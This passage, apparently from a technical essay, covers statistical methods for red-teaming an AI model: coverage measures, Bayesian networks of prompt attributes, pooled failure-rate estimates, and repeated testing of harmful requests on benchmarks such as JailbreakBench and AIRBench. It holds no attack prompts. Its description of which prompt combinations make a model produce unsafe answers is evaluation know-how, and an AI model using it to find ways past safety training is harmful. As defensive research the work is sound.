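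With so many combinations, some will look suspicious by chance, as Kuhn and colleagues warn. Suppose the assistant failed on 5% of all prompts, regardless of their attributes. With about 31 tests per triple, the average would be between one and two failures, but about 40 of the 7,680 triples would have six or more. A team should therefore test suspicious triples on new prompts before drawing conclusions.

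### Whether coverage tracks errors

There is good evidence that combinatorial coverage is informative for conventional software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* examined 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and found that the share of value combinations a suite covered was a valid predictor of how many faults it detected.

Researchers disagree about coverage measures for learned models. In 2019, Li and colleagues criticised measures based on the internal values of neural networks. They argued that nearly all possible combinations of these values correspond to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the model, rather than natural ones. If so, a test suite could raise its coverage without testing anything that resembles normal use. In their initial experiments, a test set's coverage did not correlate with the number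 of natural inputs that the model misclassified.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* replies with an experiment on handwritten digits. The researchers trained a classifier on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a map learned by an autoencoder, which places similar images near one another. They then compared the pairs of values in the upright and rotated images:

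| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

The third column rises steadily as accuracy falls, and the researchers say this clearly refutes the claim that coverage and error are unrelated. But the fourth column, the share of test combinations that the model never saw in training, hardly changes after the first rotation. That share explained the drop in the aeroplane example. The digits therefore support the opposite direction of the comparison from the aeroplanes, and a team that picks the direction after seeing the results can easily find a correlation.

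The choice of attributes matters just as much. The researchers report that the correlation disappeared when they left out the autoencoder region, because the other attributes barely change when a digit rotates. Coverage correlated with errors only when the attributes included one that reflected the cause of the errors. This is a serious limitation for red-teaming, where testers usually don't know the cause of a failure until they have found the failure.

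A second result from the same experiment is more convincing. At each angle, the researchers compared images containing at least one pair missing from the training data with the rest. At 45 degrees, the classifier got 18% of the images with missing pairs right, compared with 49% of the others. At 15 degrees, it got 81% and 96% right. The rotation is the same within each comparison, so the images with unfamiliar combinations were harder to classify. However, the reply does not directly answer Li and colleagues, because they criticised coverage of a network's internal values and this experiment measured attributes of the inputs.

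Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, tried six other datasets, including ones on wine, rice and cars. They trained three kinds of classifier and separated the test examples each classifier got right from those it got wrong. They then calculated the share of the training data's combinations missing from each group, for combinations of two, three and four attributes. The two groups differed in almost every case. Cody and Freeman take this as evidence that coverage can anticipate errors, but acknowledge that its usefulness varies greatly between datasets.

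The groups' unequal sizes could produce much of this difference. A small group contains fewer combinations, so more of the training combinations will be missing from it whether or not its examples are unusual. For rice, one classifier was right 92% of the time, which leaves about 700 correct test examples and only about 60 errors. The only classifier with almost no difference was right 48% of the time, so its two groups were nearly the same size. Cody and Freeman also found that the difference grew with accuracy, as it would if size were responsible. Drawing equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples would show whether group size explains the difference.

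Suite size causes the same problem here as it did for Input Distribution Coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of coverage measures for neural networks, lists nine studies that added inputs known to cause errors and checked whether coverage rose. Only five compared suites of the same size with different proportions of such inputs. To find out whether t-way coverage is informative for an assistant, a team could draw many suites of equal size from a large pool of labelled prompts, calculate each suite's coverage, and check whether those with higher coverage contain more distinct failures. For the running example, the team would have to use combinations of five or six attributes, because random suites of 2,000 prompts would all score close to 100% on smaller combinations.

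## Factorising the distribution of prompts with a Bayesian network

T-way coverage ignores how often users send each combination. To measure the share of probability covered, a team needs the joint distribution, which gives a probability for each of the 1,048,576 cells. The team can't estimate these probabilities by counting messages, because a sample of 10,000 messages leaves at least 99% of the cells empty. A Bayesian network calculates each cell's probability from a few small tables, which a sample of that size can fill.

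### Shortening the chain rule

By the chain rule of probability, any joint distribution equals a product with one factor for each attribute:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*₁₀) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × P(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂) × … × P(*x*₁₀ | *x*₁, …, *x*₉)

Here P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) is the probability of the second attribute's value given the value of the first. The product is exact, but it needs as many parameters as the full joint distribution. The last factor alone needs a separate distribution for each of the 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations of the other nine attributes.

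Conditional independence makes the tables smaller. Suppose misspelling rates vary by language but, within any one language, don't depend on the topic, persona or other attributes. The probability of a spelling given all nine other attributes then equals its probability given the language alone, so a table with four rows, one for each language, replaces one with 262,144.

In a Bayesian network, each attribute has a short list of parents, the attributes that its table depends on. Diagrams show an arrow from each parent to its child, and the arrows must not form a loop. An arrow represents a statistical dependence, which is not necessarily causal.

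Each row of a table has four probabilities that add up to one, so three of them are free. In a tree, one attribute (the root) has no parent and the other nine have one each, which gives 3 + 9 × 4 × 3 = 111 free parameters. If each attribute has up to two parents, the root has 3 free parameters, the next attribute has 12, and the remaining eight have 48 each, for a total of 399.

| Most parents per attribute | Free parameters | Messages per row of the largest table, from 10,000 |
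|---|---|---|
| 0 (all attributes independent) | 30 | 10,000 |
| 1 (a tree) | 111 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 399 | 625 |
| 3 | 1,407 | 156 |
| 9 (the full joint distribution) | 1,048,575 | 0.04 |

The last column is an average. Rows for rare values have far fewer messages, even in a tree.

### Learning a tree from messages

The data can come from the assistant's own logs or from public collections of chats, once someone has labelled the messages. Reliability engineers call the distribution of real use an operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) cites OpenAI's report on how groups of people use ChatGPT as the most comprehensive data of this kind. But learning a tree requires data on how often values of different attributes occur together, so published totals for single attributes are not enough.

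Chow and Liu published the standard method in 1968. It starts with the mutual information of every pair of attributes, a measure of how much knowing one helps to predict the other:

I(*X*; *Y*) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) × log₂ [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the result is in bits. It is zero if the attributes are independent. For example, suppose 40% of messages are in English and correctly spelt, 10% are in English and misspelt, 20% are in another language and correctly spelt, and 30% are in another language and misspelt. The four terms are 0.166, −0.100, −0.117 and 0.175, which add up to about 0.12 bits.

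The method then finds the maximum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the attributes without a loop and has the largest total mutual information. One way to do this is to go down the list of pairs from strongest to weakest and skip any link that would close a loop. With invented figures for four of the attributes, the list might look like this:

| Pair | Mutual information | In the tree? |
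|---|---|---|
| Persona and purpose | 0.30 bits | Yes |
| Topic and purpose | 0.22 bits | Yes |
| Topic and persona | 0.18 bits | No, it would close a loop |
| Topic and language | 0.06 bits | Yes |
| Language and persona | 0.04 bits | No |
| Language and purpose | 0.02 bits | No |

The ten attributes form 45 pairs, and the tree keeps nine of them. Any attribute can be the root, since the choice doesn't affect the resulting distribution. The team then fills in the tables from the same messages.

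The usual measure of how far a model *Q* is from the true distribution *P* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ P(*x*) × log₂ [P(*x*) / Q(*x*)]

For a tree with exact tables, the divergence has a simple form, which Bhattacharyya, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu*, give as the basis of the method:

loss = total correlation − sum of the mutual information on the tree's links

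Total correlation measures all the dependence among the attributes. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the joint distribution, where entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability. Total correlation is the same for every tree, so the tree with the most mutual information on its links loses the least. If the four attributes above had a total correlation of 0.65 bits, the tree would capture 0.58 bits and lose 0.07.

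This loss limits how wrong a coverage figure can be. By Pinsker's inequality, the true and modelled probabilities of any set of cells differ by at most √(*D*/2), where *D* is the loss in natural-log units. A loss of 0.07 bits is 0.049 natural-log units, so the coverage figure could be off by up to 16 percentage points.

With ten attributes, a team usually can't calculate the total correlation, because that would require estimating the joint distribution, which the team is trying to avoid. It can still compare two networks by checking which assigns a higher average log-probability to messages that weren't used to fit either network.

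Bhattacharyya and colleagues worked out how the number of messages needed grows as the permitted excess loss over the best tree shrinks. If the true distribution is a tree, halving the permitted excess roughly doubles the number of messages. If it isn't, halving the excess roughly quadruples the number, because the method may have to choose between two links of almost equal strength. Real prompts are unlikely to follow a tree exactly, so a team should expect to need the larger number.

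More parents per attribute can capture more of the dependence, but finding the best network with several parents per attribute is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In the running example, each extra parent also multiplies the number of messages needed to fill the tables by about four.

### Adding up the probability of the tested cells

Once the tables are ready, the covered probability of a test suite is

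covered probability = Σ Q(*x*₁ | parents) × Q(*x*₂ | parents) × … × Q(*x*₁₀ | parents)

where the sum runs over the distinct cells in the suite. Each cell requires one evaluation, a product of ten table entries. A suite of 2,000 prompts therefore takes at most 20,000 look-ups, and the program never has to visit the million untested cells because all the probabilities add up to one.

To see what sort of figure to expect, suppose the attributes are independent, and each has one common value with a probability of 70% and three rare ones with 10% each. The result depends heavily on how the team chooses its tests:

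| How the team chooses 2,000 tests | Distinct cells | Share of cells | Covered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most probable cells | 2,000 | 0.19% | 51% |
| At random from the model | about 1,500 | 0.14% | 35% |
| At random, with equal weight for every cell | about 2,000 | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Covering half of the probability is feasible because a few hundred cells account for much of it. The rest is spread thinly across many cells, so covering 90% would take about 50,600.

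Researchers already use the probability of a single row under a Chow–Liu tree to measure how typical the row is. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) scores survey answers this way, with "No Answer" as an extra value for each question. *PINE* (2026) uses the negative logarithm of the probability to judge whether an input is plausible. The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term for the root and one for each link, so a red team could see which pair of values makes a cell improbable.

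A high covered probability does not mean that the assistant is safe on the covered cells. The network describes the prompts people send, while models of failure, which come later, estimate how often the assistant fails on them. Attacks may also be so rare in the logs that leaving them all untested would hardly lower the covered probability. A team with records of past attacks could fit a second network to them and report the covered probability under each.

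### Comparing tests with real use

A network can also help a team find out how its tests differ from real use. If the team fits the same network to the users' messages (*P*) and to the test suite (*Q*), the divergence between them splits into one part for each attribute:

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σᵢ Σᵤ P(*u*) × D(P(*x*ᵢ | *u*) ‖ Q(*x*ᵢ | *u*))

Here *i* runs over the attributes and *u* over the value combinations of that attribute's parents. The formula works because the logarithm of a ratio of two products is a sum. Here is a small example in which spelling depends on language, and there are only two languages and two kinds of spelling:

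| Value | Users | Tests | Contribution to the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English rather than Swahili | 90% | 50% | 0.531 bits |
| Misspelt, among English messages | 20% | 20% | 0 bits |
| Misspelt, among Swahili messages | 30% | 5% | 0.047 bits |

Most of the divergence comes from the large share of Swahili tests, which the team may have wanted. But the team should fix the shortage of misspelt Swahili, even though it contributes only 0.047 bits. That figure is small because the formula multiplies the difference in misspelling within Swahili, 0.467 bits, by the 10% of users who write in Swahili. Before this weighting, the difference is almost as large as the difference in languages. A team should therefore look at the separate rows as well as the weighted total.

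Deliberate oversampling does no harm if the team corrects for it when estimating a failure rate. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Weighting the separate accuracies for cats and dogs by the actual ratio of the animals in Germany gives 90.7% in either case. A team can likewise test failure-prone cases more often than they occur and then reweight the results, which Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes as importance sampling. Reweighting can't correct for combinations that the suite leaves out.

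In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) applied a shared network to driving. They described each scenario by five two-valued variables (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), which gives 32 combinations. Weather and speed depended on the road type, and traffic on the time of day. They created a suite of 1,600 scenarios with extra weight on difficult conditions. For example, they weighted bad weather by a factor of 1.4.

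They then measured the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of combinations. Despite the extra weight on difficult conditions, the suite was only 0.23% away from their estimate of real driving. The distance rose with the weight they gave their initial assumptions about real driving, from 0.11% at a weight equivalent to 5 observations to 0.23% at 10 and 0.45% at 20.

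We would expect the distances to grow in proportion to this weight if the counts representing real driving had the same proportions as the suite. The close match probably reflects how the researchers set up the example, so it is weak evidence that the suite was representative. They acknowledge that test suites and estimates of real use often come from the same limited data, which can hide shared biases. A red team should use separate sets of messages to estimate real use and to write tests.

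### Drawing likely cells that no test has reached

A program draws a cell from a network by picking a value for the root, then a value for each child given its parents, until every attribute has one. If the suite already contains that cell, the program draws again. In the example where 2,000 random draws covered 35% of the probability, about two new draws in three would land in an untested cell.

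The team can also fix some values and draw the rest from the network. It might set the topic to weapons and the language to Swahili, then draw a persona, format and tone that plausibly go with them. This tests a dangerous combination more realistically than choosing the other eight values with equal probability, but it rarely produces unusual combinations that an attacker might try.

*MemSim* (2024) uses a network like this to test the memory of personal assistants. It draws simulated users with attributes such as age, gender and occupation, and then generates messages and questions from their profiles. The developers can write down the conditional probabilities or leave them to a language model, which generates an attribute's value from a prompt that contains its parents' values. Leaving them to the model saves work, but the team then has no tables from which to calculate covered probability.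 (The query generators of Rahn and colleagues likewise use language models in place of an explicit network.)

Wiesbrock recommends drawing tests from a Bayesian network for systems such as automatic trains. But he considers conditional probability tables unmanageable for large networks, since adding or changing one value can mean changing many tables. In his method, experts specify the marginals and describe the dependencies with functions, and a program calculates the tables. A red team without access to logs could use a similar method, but its covered probability would depend on the experts' guesses.

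### Bayesian-network feature coverage

The closest published precedent for measuring coverage with a Bayesian network comes from Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation of Hidden Features*. They applied it to the internal features of image classifiers. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the values of a classifier's neurons on its training data, and reduce each layer to a few features with principal component analysis or a similar method.
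2. Cut the range of each feature into intervals, so that it behaves like an attribute with a few listed values.
3. Build a network in which every feature's parents are all the features in the previous layer.
4. Fill in the tables using the test images.

Feature coverage is the share of a feature's intervals that have at least a small probability *ε* in these tables, averaged over all the features. Feature-dependence coverage is the corresponding share of entries in the conditional tables. An entry also counts as covered if its interval is rare among the tests overall, which avoids counting the same gap twice. In a small example from the paper, two tables have all eight entries covered and two have seven, so feature-dependence coverage is 15/16, or 94%.

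Both measures count table entries rather than adding up the probability of real inputs. An interval counts the same whether it contains half of all real images or one in a thousand. The measures are therefore closer to t-way coverage than to covered probability, and the network determines which combinations to count. The tables are also large because each feature has so many parents. If a layer has five features with five intervals each, every table in the next layer has 3,125 rows.

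Berthier and colleagues used the measures to generate new tests for two small classifiers of handwritten digits. Their program chose an interval that the tests had rarely reached, found an image close to it, and calculated the smallest change that should move the image into the interval. They ran the program 360 times with feature coverage as the target and 360 times with feature-dependence coverage. Each run began with 10, 100 or 1,000 images and lasted up to 100 rounds.

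When the target was feature coverage, 10% to 60% of the rounds produced a new test. But the number of new tests did not correlate with the gain in coverage. Coverage rose in jumps and often stayed flat for many rounds. Most of the misclassified images appeared in the first 30 to 40 rounds. The program found most of them when the researchers had added intervals for values outside the range of the training data.

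When the target was feature-dependence coverage, many runs stopped early. Some had covered every dependence but missed some intervals, and others had run out of new things to try. Berthier and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't register small improvements, because an image counts only when it enters a new interval. They did not check whether test sets with higher coverage expose more errors, so the experiments show that a program can raise the score but provide little evidence that a high score is useful.

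No published study appears to have applied this kind of coverage measure to prompts. Despite its similar name, *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) addresses a different problem, which is how many of the requirements listed in a single prompt are covered by a set of tests. It counts a requirement as covered if directing a language model's attention to it makes the model assign a higher probability to a test. Covered probability for a red-team suite is a reasonable proposal that combines established methods, but nobody seems to have validated it.

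### When every pair looks independent

A tree uses only pairs of attributes, so it can completely miss a dependence among three. Suppose messages are either English or Chinese and either direct or hypothetical, with all four combinations equally common. Direct English and hypothetical Chinese messages are always short, and the other two combinations are always long, so length is the exclusive-or of language and directness.

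Half of the English messages are long, and so are half of the Chinese ones. The same is true of direct and hypothetical messages. Every pair of attributes has a mutual information of zero, although any two attributes determine the third. The total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and every tree loses all of it.

The tree therefore treats the three attributes as independent and gives each of the eight combinations a probability of 1/8. Only four of them occur, so half of the probability goes to impossible combinations. The estimated covered probability would be 50% for a suite that tests each of the four real combinations, when it should be 100%, and also 50% for a suite that tests only the four impossible ones, when it should be zero.

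Such a perfect pattern is unlikely in ordinary messages, where a dependence among three attributes usually also shows up between some pairs of them. It is much more likely in a designed test suite. The small covering array from earlier, with the tests 000, 011, 101 and 110, has this pattern. If a team fits a tree to such a suite to compare it with real use, the model will assign probability to combinations the suite never tests.

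A network in which length has both language and directness as parents represents the example exactly. But a program that adds one arrow at a time may never find it, because the first arrow alone doesn't improve the fit. The team can look for such cases by calculating the mutual information of two attributes separately for each value of a third. In the example, this gives one bit instead of zero. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that this calculation can reliably detect a conditional dependence. For attributes with four values, it needs roughly four times as many messages as testing a pair. The team would have to check 120 sets of three attributes, and could still miss a pattern among four.

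A team can check the final figure more simply by labelling a fresh random sample of real messages and counting how many fall in tested cells. With 2,000 messages, the result should be within about two percentage points of the true covered probability, if the labels are right. In the example, the first suite would score 100% and the second zero, which would make the error in the tree obvious. When such samples are available, this estimate is more trustworthy than the network's. The network is still useful for choosing untested cells with high probability and for finding which attributes account for a mismatch.

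### Zero counts and changes in use

A combination that never appears in the logs may still occur in real use. Suppose language is the parent of spelling, and the logs contain 20 Swahili messages, none of them disguised with symbols. Raw counts would give Swahili disguised with symbols a probability of zero, along with all 65,536 cells that contain that combination. If even one user later sends such a message, the divergence between real use and the model becomes infinite.

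The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds imaginary messages to the counts. Add-one smoothing gives each of the four spellings one extra Swahili message, so the estimate for disguised spelling becomes 1/24, or 4.2%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that add-one smoothing works well for Bayesian networks given enough data. But with only 20 messages, the estimate depends heavily on the amount added. Adding 0.1 instead of 1 gives 0.5%, which would reduce the credit for testing disguised Swahili prompts by a factor of more than eight. Red teams often care about such rare combinations.

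One solution is to report a range. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates operational profiles with an imprecise Dirichlet model, which fixes the total number of imaginary messages but not how they are distributed. If two imaginary messages are added to the 20 Swahili messages, none of which has disguised spelling, the estimated probability of disguised spelling in Swahili lies between 0/22 and 2/22, or between zero and 9%. If the logs had 2,000 Swahili messages and still none with disguised spelling, the upper limit would fall to 0.1%. If the range is wide, the team needs more data before it relies on the figure.

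Smoothing should not add probability to impossible combinations, such as an opening message that refers back to an earlier answer. If the tree links directness to both format and place, the team can set the forbidden entries in those tables to zero, which also rules out opening with a request for a rewrite. If either link is missing, the team has to remove the impossible cells and rescale the remaining probabilities.

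Even an accurate model goes out of date. Suppose a suite covers 60% of the probability within English messages and 10% within Swahili ones. If 10% of messages are in Swahili and the rest are in English, the covered probability is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%. If the share of Swahili rises to 30%, coverage falls to 45%, although neither the suite nor the assistant has changed.

To detect such shifts, Berthier and colleagues propose keeping the network's arrows, refitting its tables to new data and comparing the probabilities. A red team could do this with each month's messages and use the divergence for each attribute to find what has changed. Even if use had not changed, two samples of 10,000 messages would differ by about 0.016 bits on average for a tree with 111 parameters. The team should also relearn the arrows from time to time, because refitted tables can't represent a new dependence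 between unlinked attributes.

Use also differs between groups of users. Zhao argues that reliability depends on who uses a system, since two people with the same program may encounter its faults at very different rates. A suite that covers half of all use might therefore cover little of what a Swahili-speaking clinic sends. If the team has enough messages from such a group, it can fit separate tables for that group and recalculate the covered probability.

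## Predicting failure rates in cells with little or no data

Coverage figures describe where a team has tested, but they give no failure rate for the cells it missed. To estimate how often the assistant fails overall, the team needs two numbers for every cell:

overall risk = Σ P(*c*) × *f*(*c*)

Here P(*c*) is the probability of cell *c*, which a Bayesian network can supply, and *f*(*c*) is the failure rate in that cell. Rare cells can make up most of the sum. Suppose 98% of messages fall in cells where the assistant fails 0.1% of the time, and 2% fall in cells where it fails 10% of the time. The overall risk is about 0.3%, and the rare cells account for two-thirds of it.

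A cell's raw failure rate is its number of failures divided by its number of tests. With three tests, the rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and with no tests it is undefined. Any useful estimate for a sparse cell therefore has to use information from other cells.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between judging each cell only by its own tests and giving every cell the same average. It starts with a prior, a distribution of the failure rates that the team considers plausible before it tests a cell. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which has a mean *m* and a strength *s*, the number of tests that the prior is worth. After *k* failures in *n* tests, the estimate is

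(*ms* + *k*) / (*s* + *n*)

With a mean of 1% and a strength of 100, the prior acts like one failure in 100 imaginary tests:

| Tests | Failures | Raw rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 1.00% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 0.97% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 1.94% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 0.25% |
| 300 | 100 | 33% | 25% |

Three tests barely change the estimate, while 300 tests mostly override the prior. The 1% estimate for the untested cell is the team's assumption, with no evidence from that cell behind it. If the tested cells account for 35% of use and have an average estimate of 0.97%, the overall risk comes to 0.99%, but most of that figure comes from the assumed 1%. If the untested cells actually fail 5% of the time, the overall risk is 3.6%.

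The shape of the prior matters as well as its mean. This prior gives a cell about a 1 in 34,000 chance of a failure rate above 10%, which implies that about 31 of the 1,048,576 cells are above that rate. A failure that depends on three particular values would affect 16,384 cells, so the prior nearly rules out the kind of failure that red teams look for.

A team can estimate the prior from its own results instead of choosing it. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* does this for groups of related tasks, such as different kinds of coding. The tasks in a group share a prior mean and strength, which the method estimates from their combined results. If the tasks' failure rates differ widely, the estimated strength is low and each task's own results count for more.

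This requires several tests per cell. With only one test in each, the results would look the same whether every cell fails 1% of the time or 1% of the cells fail every time. In the running example, nearly all of 2,000 randomly chosen prompts land in different cells, so the team would have to test some cells repeatedly or pool results within larger boxes.

Experts who are unsure of the prior can give the same method ranges for its mean and strength, and it produces a range of estimates. Suppose the team thinks the mean could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2% and the strength anywhere from 50 to 200. The estimate for an untested cell is then 0.5% to 2%. After three tests without a failure, the range is only slightly lower, at 0.47% to 1.97%. After 300 tests without a failure, it falls to between 0.07% and 0.8%.

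Pooling can mislead when the group contains an exception. The method's published test data include two reading-comprehension benchmarks, BoolQ and RACE-H, in the same group. For three of the four models, the scores on the two benchmarks differed by no more than seven percentage points, but GPT-4o scored 91% on BoolQ and 55% on RACE-H. If a team had tested GPT-4o thoroughly on BoolQ and asked it only three questions from RACE-H, a strong shared prior would have hidden its weakness on RACE-H.

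### Regression on the attributes

A single average ignores what the team knows about a cell. If the assistant often fails in Swahili and often fails on stories, an untested cell with both values should get a higher estimate than one with neither. Logistic regression makes such predictions by adding up the effects of the attributes:

log [*f* / (1 − *f*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁(*x*₁) + … + *b*₁₀(*x*₁₀)

The fraction in brackets is the odds of failure. Each of the 10 attributes has one baseline value and three others whose effects must be estimated, so the running example has 1 + 10 × 3 = 31 parameters. Interactions between pairs add nine parameters for each of the 45 pairs of attributes, for a total of 436. Adding interactions among all triples would bring the total to 3,676. If the assistant fails on 1% of 2,000 prompts, the team has only 20 failures from which to estimate these effects.

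The usual remedy is a penalty that pulls the estimated effects towards zero unless the data support them. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong et al., 2024) used such a penalty to measure how well a model works for small groups of people. One test evaluated a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital, using samples of 5,000 patients in 32 groups defined by race, age and gender. In one sample, 620 patients were women over 80, but only six of these women were Hispanic, and nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients.

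Their regression includes an effect for each group and separate effects for race, age and gender. It reproduces each group's raw rate if there is no penalty and gives every group the same average if the penalty is very large. The researchers chose a penalty in between by checking predictions on data left out of the fit. They compared the estimates with rates from the full dataset of about 74,000 hospital admissions. Regression and simple pooling towards an average were both much more accurate than raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, where regression tended to be slightly better than pooling. This is good evidence for borrowing information from other cells when a cell has a few tests, but it doesn't establish that the method works for cells with none.

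A regression's prediction for an untested combination can be completely wrong. Suppose the assistant fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts, or odds of 1 to 999. Writing in Swahili multiplies the odds by five, and so does asking for a story. If the model includes separate effects for language and format but no interaction between them, it predicts odds of 25 to 999 for Swahili stories, or 2.4%. As long as the suite contains no Swahili stories, it makes this prediction whether the true rate is 0% or 100%.

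Adding an interaction term for the pair doesn't help without data, because the penalty leaves the term at zero and the prediction is still 2.4%. If the suite contains the pair, a large interaction is easy to find. A random suite has about 125 prompts for each pair of values, so a true rate of 60% would produce about 75 failures instead of the three that the separate effects predict. But the same problem arises for larger combinations, which have fewer tests or none.

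The prediction also depends on the scale on which the model adds effects. Herlihy and colleagues add differences in the rates themselves, so the same example gives 0.1% + 0.4% + 0.4% = 0.9%. An actual rate of 2.4% would count as an interaction in their model but not in the logistic one. They suggest testing for interactions by checking whether adding terms for combinations makes the model fit significantly better. A negative result may only mean that there is too little data. In the diabetes example, they found no significant differences between groups in how often the model missed patients who later returned to hospital. They attribute this to small samples and do not conclude that the groups fared equally.

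### Deciding what to test again

The uncertainty in these estimates can guide further testing. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, apply this idea to a fixed list of prompts that a model may answer differently each time. They give each prompt its own Beta prior and update it after every answer. They aim to count the prompts whose pass rate is above a threshold, such as harmful requests that the model refuses more than 95% of the time.

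If *q* is the probability that a prompt is above the threshold, the variance of this count is the sum of *q*(1 − *q*) over all prompts. A prompt with *q* = 0.5 contributes 0.25, while one with *q* = 0.99 contributes about 0.01. At each step, the program picks the prompt whose next answer is expected to reduce the variance most.

On two benchmarks for AI agents, one with 15 household tasks in a text-based simulation and the other with 27 web-search questions, this method needed 43–44% fewer answers than cycling through the prompts in order. With 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and a threshold of 95%, it gave no clear advantage. GPT-4o-mini refused most of the requests consistently, and confirming that each one was above such a high threshold took many answers in any order. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the method needed 54–84% fewer answers on the same requests.

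Repeated testing also showed a 90% probability that, for at least one of the harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate was below 2%. An average across the requests would hide this weakness.

Kher and colleagues treat prompts as independent, so results on one prompt never change the estimate for another. They leave partial pooling to future work. Their prior for the harmful requests assumes that a model refuses a given request either nearly always or nearly never. This prior has a mean of 50% and carries only as much weight as one test. Even so, it largely determines the estimate when a prompt has had very few tests. A prompt with no failures in three tests gets an estimated failure rate of 12.5% under this prior, compared with 0.97% in the earlier example.

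*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* does use results on some prompts to predict failures on others. The researchers sent 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench to two small models, five times each. They trained a program on the results, using each prompt's embedding and 35 features of its text, such as length and readability. The program then ranked the prompts that had not failed by predicted risk. A separate run with 150 answers per prompt revealed which of them could fail:

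| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, five per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in five answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the longer run | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Failures among the tenth ranked riskiest | 201 of 493 (40.8%) | 40 of 561 (7.1%) |

The average failure rate hardly changed between the two runs, but the longer run found many more prompts that could fail. For Qwen, the riskiest tenth contained 2.54 times as many of these hidden failures as a random tenth, and for Gemma it contained 1.87 times as many. Even so, about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four-fifths of Gemma's were outside that tenth.

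Ranking prompts by their similarity to the five nearest prompts that had failed worked almost as well, at 2.40 and 1.68 times. Logistic regression on the same features as the main program reached only 1.63 and 1.54 times. The main program's decision trees can combine up to three features, so interactions between features may explain part of its advantage, but the experiment did not isolate their effect.

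Judging errors may also affect the result. The automated judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 answers. Even a judge that wrongly flagged only one safe answer in 1,000 would have a 14% chance of flagging at least one of 150 answers to a prompt that never produced an unsafe answer. Some of the predicted risk may therefore come from prompts whose answers the judge tends to misclassify. A smaller test on another benchmark, StrongREJECT, is inconclusive. Without a safety instruction, three of Qwen's 21 hidden failures were in the tenth ranked riskiest, compared with about two expected in a random tenth.

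The program's scores rank prompts, but the researchers did not check whether the scores match actual failure rates. A team can use such scores to choose its next tests but can't put them into the formula for overall risk.

### When pooled rates reverse

Pooling results over an attribute can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the red team gets these results from its 2,000 prompts:

| Topic | English failures | Swahili failures |
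|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 80 of 800 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Weapons | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Both topics | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 46 of 1,000 (4.6%) |

The assistant fails more often in Swahili on both topics, but Swahili looks safer overall because most of the Swahili prompts are about weapons, where failures are rare. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, define as a comparison between two groups that reverses, or in some cases disappears, in every subgroup. They mention a well-known study of kidney stones, in which one treatment had the higher recovery rate overall but the lower rate for both small and large stones.

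A model that uses language but not topic would predict a lower failure rate for untested Swahili cells than for English ones, which is wrong for both topics. Including topic in the regression fixes this. If users write about the two topics equally often in each language, the correct failure rates are 5.5% for English and 8.5% for Swahili. If their messages in each language have the same mix of topics as the tests, the pooled rates are correct for the average message in that language, but they don't measure the effect of switching language.

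A team can't easily check for every such reversal, because the number of possible comparisons grows exponentially with the number of attributes. But many reversals are redundant, including between 20% and 48% of those in the real datasets that Yang and colleagues examined. For example, if every nurse in a suite asks for educational reasons and nobody else does, persona and purpose will produce the same reversal.

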